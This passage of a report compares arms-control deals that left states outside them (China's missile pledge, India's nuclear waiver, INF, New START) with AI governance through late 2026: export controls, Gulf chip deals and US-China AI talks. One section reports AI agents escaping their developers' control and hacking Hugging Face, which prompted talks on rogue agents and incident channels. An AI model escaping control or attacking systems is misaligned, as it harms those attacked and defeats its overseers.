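Republicans in Congress expected to need sanctions. An aide to Senator Fred Thompson, who had proposed a law requiring sanctions on Chinese arms exporters, told Scoblic that they would come back to the issue "in one way or another". Even officials who welcomed the promise said its value would depend on how China carried it out.

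#### The dispute over Pakistan and the membership bid

The new Bush administration imposed sanctions on 1 September 2001, less than ten months after the pledge. It accused the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation of selling missile components to a Pakistani state company, as Wagner reported in *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation* (2001). The *Washington Times*, citing intelligence officials, had already reported twelve shipments that year for missiles with ranges of 750 and 2,000 kilometres. China's foreign ministry called the intelligence an invention, and Pakistan denied receiving any Chinese missile technology in recent years.

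The dispute may have been partly about what the pledge covered. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that by March 2002 China had still not issued the export law it had promised and was insisting on exempting contracts that predated the agreement. The American government did not accept this exemption, but under it a Chinese official could have known about the shipments and still maintained that China was keeping its promise.

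China finally published its missile export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, two months before President Jiang Zemin met President George W. Bush. The list followed that of the Missile Technology Control Regime. By then China had adopted most of the regime's rules on paper, but it had no vote in the regime.

In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Clinton administration had encouraged it to do so, although Congress had set conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2001). In the weeks before the regime's 34 members met in Seoul that October, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies. The members could not reach the consensus required for admission. An American official said of the Chinese, "They're not there yet," according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004).

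China was still outside the MTCR in May 2026. According to official American reports summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in transferring complete missiles, but Chinese companies and individuals still sell parts and materials. Most of the cases that the United States raised with China in 2022 were unresolved a year later. In April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

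The pledges thus coincided with a change from state sales of whole missiles to a trade in components that the government tolerates or fails to stop. They were probably not its only cause, since over the same years China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted American nuclear technology and sought permanent normal trade relations with the United States. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, doubted that China was simply unable to stop the remaining trade. He said in 2017 that "over time it becomes a choice" when a government neglects the problem for twenty years.

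### The nuclear deal with India, 2005–2008

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998. It has never joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response to India's first nuclear test. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply countries other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if those countries accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections at all their nuclear facilities, a condition suppliers call full-scope safeguards. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

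In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. The United States would work to change its own law and the NSG's rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel.

India published its plan to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities in March 2006. It had 22 thermal power reactors in operation or under construction, and it offered to place 14 of them under safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium for weapons. India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civil. Foreign suppliers had already made safeguards a condition for six of the 14, so the plan opened eight more reactors to inspectors.

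#### The waiver of September 2008

The United States could not keep its side of the bargain alone, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) changes its guidelines by consensus. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. The members met again in Vienna from 4 to 6 September and adopted an exception for India, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), which lists China among the participating governments.

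The exception lifted the requirement for full-scope safeguards on trade with India's civil programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) bases it on India's commitments to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, bring its export controls into line with the group's, and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.

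Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India makes no direct reference to future tests, though it obliges members to report their transfers to India at each plenary meeting. If India tested again, a government that wanted to stop supplying it could argue that the basis for the waiver had gone, but another government could disagree and keep selling.

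Every member consented, but some did so reluctantly. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said the United States had put strong-arm pressure on six governments that openly opposed the deal. Their resistance still had some effect. On 5 September, during the meeting, the Indian foreign minister publicly restated his country's commitments, and the final text cites that statement. France had no comparable chance to improve the 1935 naval agreement, because Britain signed it on the day the French note arrived in London.

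#### What critics predicted

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to make an exception for India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would do harm for decades. The association expected the exception to undermine both the NSG and the already troubled NPT. It reasoned that countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for civil technology, and India was now getting the technology while keeping its weapons.

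Singh saw the same decision as the end of India's long isolation. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), he called it a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". India had a fair case on exports, though not on its own weapons, because unlike Pakistan's chief weapons scientist, A. Q. Khan, it had not supplied other countries' bomb programmes.

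The forecast about the NPT has not come true in any obvious way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine nuclear-armed states in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and all nine had weapons before the waiver. The treaty's parties agreed on a final document at their 2010 review conference, two years after the waiver. They failed to agree on one at the next three conferences, the latest in May 2026, but SIPRI traces the treaty's weakness to the nuclear powers' neglect of disarmament, without mentioning the Indian exception.

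Critics also feared that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for weapons. SIPRI believes that India slightly enlarged its arsenal again in 2025 and is concentrating on missiles that can reach all of China. This is consistent with the fear, but India had strong reasons to build such weapons anyway.

#### China's reactors in Pakistan

The better evidence for the critics comes from Pakistan. Like India, it has nuclear weapons, has not joined the NPT and keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. China built a reactor for it at Chashma and signed a contract for a second on 5 May 2004, shortly before joining the NSG. The group's rules exempted both reactors because their contracts predated China's membership.

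In October 2008, a month after the India waiver, China agreed to build two more reactors for Pakistan. American officials said that China would have to ask the NSG for an exception, and decided to vote against one. China argued that the new reactors were "based on" an agreement it had made with Pakistan in 2003, and went ahead. According to the American reading, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2026, only the first two of China's five reactor projects at Chashma comply with its commitments to the group. China had made much the same argument in the missile dispute, citing earlier contracts.

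China's nuclear trade with Pakistan was much older than the Indian deal, so the timing of the sales does not show that China was copying it. The contract for the second Chashma reactor predated the American offer to India by more than a year, and China would probably have wanted to continue the trade without the waiver. But the waiver made objections harder to sustain, because the United States was now defending a rule from which it had just obtained an exception for its own partner.

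India's exception applied to all suppliers and had the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), while China sold on its own interpretation of the rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Obama administration did not press its concerns strongly. The NSG had no way to penalise a member that went ahead.

#### India in 2026

The waiver gave India access to trade but not membership in the group. India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. China opposed admitting India, arguing that the group first needed common criteria for countries outside the NPT. In June 2026 India was still gathering statements of support, including one from Slovakia reported in the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

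In June 2016 India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which had turned China away. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which India wants to join. Both groups admit members by consensus, so each country can block the other's entry.

Nuclear trade with India has grown slowly, and eighteen years after the waiver India's power industry had yet to receive most of what the deal offered. Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but did not clear the last administrative obstacle to uranium exports until 9 July 2026, according to Dutta's *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (2026). Foreign reactor builders had long worried about their liability for accidents, and India amended its law in 2025 partly to cap that liability. In August 2026 India published draft rules for private operators and proven foreign designs, as the Express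 Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reported. India hopes to raise its nuclear capacity twelvefold to 100 gigawatts over two decades.

### American–Russian limits that left China out

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, 846 of them American.

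China was not a party to the 1987 INF Treaty and neither made nor received concessions under it. Its absence hardly mattered to a treaty about missiles in Europe, but over the next three decades China built a large force of the kind of missiles that the two parties had banned for themselves. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

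Some of Russia's neighbours had ground-launched missiles of the kind that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned for Russia and the United States. In October 2007 the American and Russian governments jointly called on other countries to give up these missiles, but none joined the ban.

#### How far China explains the American exit in 2019

The United States gave Russian cheating as its official reason for leaving the INF Treaty. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of developing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, and Russia later deployed the missile. On 4 December 2018 the American government declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and left on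 2 August, after the six months the treaty required.

President Trump, however, had announced the decision in October 2018, before that deadline was set. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), he cited the Russian violation but also argued that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Cameron (2019), in *The U.S. officially withdrew from the INF Treaty*, also pointed to a "China factor" behind the end of an American–Soviet treaty.

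Later events support this. Days after the US left the INF Treaty, American officials were talking about putting intermediate-range missiles in Asia within months, and China threatened countermeasures, according to an Associated Press report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2019). In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

But some analysts disputed the military need. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020) explains their argument that the United States could respond to both Russia and China with missiles on ships and aircraft, since the treaty covered only land-based missiles. Land-based missiles are cheaper to keep in place and would free ships for other tasks, but they need an Asian ally willing to host them.

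Neither the Russian violation nor China's missiles alone can explain the date, because both were several years old by 2018. The violation gave the United States a legal ground for leaving and won it the support of its NATO allies. China's missiles gave it a reason not to try harder to save the treaty. If Russia had complied, an American president could still have left, but only by abandoning a working agreement because of the forces of a country that had never signed it. The Russian breach was therefore probably the more important cause.

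Russia has since used the freedom as well, firing its new Oreshnik intermediate-range missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026. SIPRI reports that Russia is also building a base for the missile in Belarus.

#### New START and its expiry

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. China was again not a party.

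In 2020 the first Trump administration tried and failed to bring China into the talks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it then proposed a short extension of New START on condition that Russia accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. In early 2021 President Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to a full five-year extension.

New START was in trouble well before it expired, for reasons unrelated to China. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, stopped sending data and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Even so, *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that American assessments had found no large-scale Russian breach of the numerical limits.

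In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Messmer (2026) notes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the offer left out the inspections and data exchanges used to check compliance, and that Russia was developing strategic weapons that the limits did not cover.

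American officials gave reasons that concerned both Russia and China. Trump called New START a bad bargain and said Russia was grossly violating it (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained about Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. He also told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with "only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). Yet a month before the treaty expired, Trump had told the *New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

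DiNanno's argument resembles the Admiralty's worry about fighting Germany and Japan together. New START gave the United States equality with Russia alone, so any Chinese force left it behind the two combined. A fleet may need to match its enemies ship for ship, but a country can deter two nuclear powers if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate against both. Those who want a larger arsenal and those who do not disagree mainly about how many weapons that takes, and whether the United States must also be able to destroy Chinese and Russian missiles in their silos.

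China's arsenal was not yet large enough to make including China urgent. SIPRI puts it at about 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile. But it roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, so a new long-term treaty that left China out would soon have looked out of date. A one-year extension carried much less risk of that.

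#### After February 2026

The end of the treaty did not immediately start a race to deploy more weapons. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years, and notes that advocates of a larger American force cite China's new weapons as justification.

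China's disarmament ambassador said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, and that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. An outsider with a much smaller force has little reason to accept a cap unless it gets something in return, and the United States had not said what it would offer.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Xi's statement left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. That morning, however, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do.

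Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds to speak of renewed talks on nuclear arms control, according to the Lenta.ru news report *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). Daryl Kimball pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

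### Consent, verification and imitation

Of the three approaches, only the Indian exception needed other governments' agreement, and it was also the slowest to arrange. More than three years passed between the joint announcement and the waiver, whereas Britain took four weeks to accept Hitler's offer. The delay gave reluctant suppliers time to attach conditions and made the result a rule of the group, so none of them could later say, as France did in 1935, that the deal had released them from their own obligations. Although they all consented, some were less content with the deal than others, and China still interpreted the rules its own way in Pakistan.

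Verification varied even more. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements by their form of oversight, which may be independent verification, self-reporting by the parties, or consultation alone. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight. On this scale, the 1935 notes provided for consultation, and the 1937 treaty added self-reporting, under which Germany supplied false figures.

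China's missile pledge of 2000 included no verification, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. Reaching a conclusion that way could take years, and China could dismiss the result as invented. India's safeguards are far stronger, since IAEA inspectors can visit the reactors on the civil list. But India chose which reactors to list, and the safeguards don't cover the eight it left off.

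The INF Treaty had the most intrusive inspections of all these agreements, but they ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of violating it. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In the last years of both treaties, each side therefore monitored the other mainly from a distance, and the lack of inspections made it easier for American opponents of the treaties to say that Russia could not be trusted. Inspections of Russian bases could not have resolved the complaint that neither treaty bound China.

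Imitation is the hardest effect to establish. China's reactor sales followed the Indian waiver but had earlier origins, and no other country outside the NPT has obtained an exception like India's. Leaving a state outside a regime also affected other states. Once the United States insisted that a new treaty include China, Russia could respond with its own demand that Britain and France be counted too. Neither country has agreed to limits. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and said that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

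## Agreements on AI and those outside them, 2023 to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty caps frontier AI, and no government has promised another that it will limit the size, abilities or number of the models its companies train. The treaties that researchers have written for this purpose are still drafts. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence.

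AI has no limitation regime like the one the Washington treaty created, so strictly speaking nobody can yet make a separate deal with a power outside one. But governments and companies have accepted weaker restraints, which bilateral deals could strengthen or undermine. The United States has already made such deals with China and with two Gulf states.

### Laws, promises and export controls

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding limit on frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft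 and report serious incidents.

The threshold triggers duties but does not limit how large a model can be. A company may train a model a hundred times larger if it meets the same requirements. Similarly, a government under the 1936 London treaty could build as many ships as it liked if it declared them first.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. American and Chinese companies that offer models there have the same duties as European ones, and no agreement between their governments could release them. But the Act exempts purely military uses, and research and testing before release. It largely does not cover a company that trains a powerful model and never offers it in Europe.

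Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, under rules that mostly concern content. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump revoked an order in January 2025 that had required developers to report their largest training runs. His administration later set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but ThePrint reported that the government had not released the criteria.

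Companies have promised more than most of these laws require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is stricter than anything in the European law. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own models and can revise its framework when a competitor pulls ahead.

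The Seoul signatories included Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek, which soon became the best-known Chinese developer, did not sign, but that December it and sixteen other Chinese companies made similar promises through a domestic industry alliance. Participation in voluntary commitments therefore does not divide along national borders.

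American export controls restrict other countries and leave the United States free to build AI. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China, while American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls are more like Part V of the Treaty of Versailles than the Washington treaty, although Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles and China never agreed to the controls.

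The United States can also relax the controls on its own. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports by their own chip-equipment makers in 2023, after the United States urged them to. If the United States made larger concessions to China without consulting them, they would have a complaint similar to France's in 1935.

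In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

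### Who is entering

Chinese AI developers are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chipmakers are. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. An agreement among only American companies would therefore give them little time before a competitor outside it caught up.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek did so with its R1 model in January 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI have done the same with their own models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A future limit on training would not affect models already in circulation, though downloading one does not give a country the chips and engineers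 it needs to build the next.

American companies say some Chinese competitors caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies also commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is mainly about whose outputs a developer may use.

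If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, they would slow down when American companies did, and the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing at the frontier than critics fear. If they can advance without those models, a one-sided pause would let them catch up. The number of exchanges shows that they valued access to Claude, but it does not show how well they could have done without it.

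Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two governments need to settle for their talks to succeed. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the American lead was the best defence.

### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but do not make advanced chips, so the American government largely decides how quickly they can enter the AI field. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the computing power most countries, including these two, could import. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day. Deals with individual buyers replaced the general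 quota.

Two days later in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

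The first large approvals for local companies were more cautious. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The United States and Saudi Arabia also signed an agreement on AI cooperation that month.

These terms limit how many chips the Gulf companies receive and who may use them, but set no ceiling on the models those companies may train. In return for access, the United States got investment, sales and somewhat weaker ties between the Gulf states and Chinese suppliers. It did not need other governments' consent because it had dropped a quota that it had set itself.

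American officials can use the required reports to check compliance, and American companies were to run most of the Emirati capacity. Officials can also refuse later licences, which is a serious threat because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. They have a harder time finding out who is renting the computing power from abroad, and for what. A chip can stay in Abu Dhabi, as its licence requires, while a customer in another country trains a model on it.

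David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the Abu Dhabi announcement, argued that the United States would push the Gulf states towards China if it refused to sell. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that deals made without a new chip rule would leave an opening for the Chinese Communist Party. The deals may also increase the number of governments whose agreement a future limit would need, and those governments would enter negotiations with large data centres already built.

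### American and Chinese talks before September 2026

In November 2023, the American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold formal talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Part of the problem was what Brookings describes as a mismatch between a team of American technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials.

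The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China appears to have treated them as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

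The United States and China reached their most concrete result on AI in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's confirmation, which set no agenda.

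Over the summer, AI agents that had escaped their developers' control gave the United States and China a subject for talks. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* connected those incidents with the American plan to bring up AI-directed attacks during Xi's visit. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, and they agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent wanted the two governments to work out protocols for rogue agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

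Bessent named one case, in which agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they chose, but his government had made no rule requiring them to.

### The terms of September

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and each government published its own version of what the two leaders had agreed. The American terms below come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese terms come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

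| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

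The two versions match closely except in what they call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement did not use that term. Most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. Unless the two governments settle on a meaning, they could disagree about whether a particular failure should be raised through the channel.

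The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to deal with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model. The published terms define neither a frontier model nor an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear how serious an incident had to be before one government told the other, and what it would then say. The negotiators of 1922 had to agree on the definition of a ton before they could limit anything, and the two governments had not yet agreed on comparable definitions for AI.

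Neither government limited its own AI development or gave up much else. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). No other country was a party to the terms, but the terms did not release either side from a promise to anyone else, so no third government had the grievance France had in 1935.

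The channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. But to give such a warning, a government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and perhaps reveal what that system can do. Neither government could easily find out about an incident that the other kept quiet.

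The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

### What the November meetings produced

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover more than emergencies. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of decisions. That would bring the talks closer to the work of AI developers, though neither government would have to act on what it learned.

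Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had reached an understanding about military AI, which he described in several ways. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

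A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first commitment, but probably not the other two. Under the last, an officer could approve a campaign and leave AI to select every target in it.

The official Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account attributes this view to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions, although it records agreement on other points, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship.

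The agreement Bessent described may still be real, since leaders can reach an understanding in conversation that one of them prefers not to publish. But China has not publicly accepted his wording. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so each could quote it back to the other.

There is also no obvious way to check compliance. British observers could at least measure the *Scharnhorst*'s length and beam from a photograph, but a weapon that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not. The same weapon may work either way, depending on a software setting. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

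Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. That competition continued, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The United States made no public concession on chips in return for the military understanding, and had tightened its controls earlier that week.

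Trump also told the leaders at the summit that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to Moneycontrol's *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). Other governments thus learned that the United States would discuss the risks with China but did not want common rules.

### Hopes and objections

Many supporters of the dialogue expect little from it at first. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told ThePrint that the results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents together would be an important start. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese officials worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. Americans usually raise the same worry about China, and a dialogue lets each government ask about the other's rules.

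Chinese supporters make a similar case. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. Teng, an analyst quoted in China Daily, recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. He called cooperation on shared dangers "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

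The Cold War comparison supports a hotline better than a limit. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings without slowing an arms race.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* doubts that the leaders' support will be enough. It argues that unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through on decisions, the result will be "a channel rather than a process". The evidence so far favours this view. The Treasury led the American side, and the first round took place within the existing trade consultations, according to China Youth Online's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). That gives the talks access to powerful officials but also exposes them to tariff disputes.

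Others object to what the United States is doing alongside the talks. A *China Daily* editorial of 12 November 2026 accused it of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026).

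American advocates of strict controls have the opposite fear, that the administration will seek good relations by trading chips for promises it cannot check. Nothing in the published terms of September or November supports this. The sale of H200 chips is better evidence for their concern, but Trump approved it months before the dialogue began.

Countries outside the talks have a different reason to be uneasy. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told Chinese state radio that the dialogue would give global AI governance two engines to lead it. Governments in Europe or India might not welcome that. The others lose nothing by being absent while the two powers discuss only hotlines and good practice, but they would lose a good deal if the two went on to decide which models were safe to release, or how much computing power each country could have, and then presented the decision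 to everyone else.

The talks may yet move in that direction. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that they next address what developers must do before they release a system. Any requirements the two countries agreed on would be the first American–Chinese rules to restrain AI companies themselves, and would immediately raise the question of whether developers in other countries had to follow them too.

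## What proposed AI treaties offer newcomers, and how far the 1935 case applies

No government has formally proposed a treaty that would cap frontier AI, but researchers have drafted some. These drafts have to deal with the problem that Germany posed for the naval powers, which is that a country outside the limits could soon threaten the countries inside them.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

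Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

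The draft limits the computing used to train AI models. Parties would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure at which the European AI Act presumes a systemic risk. DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further.

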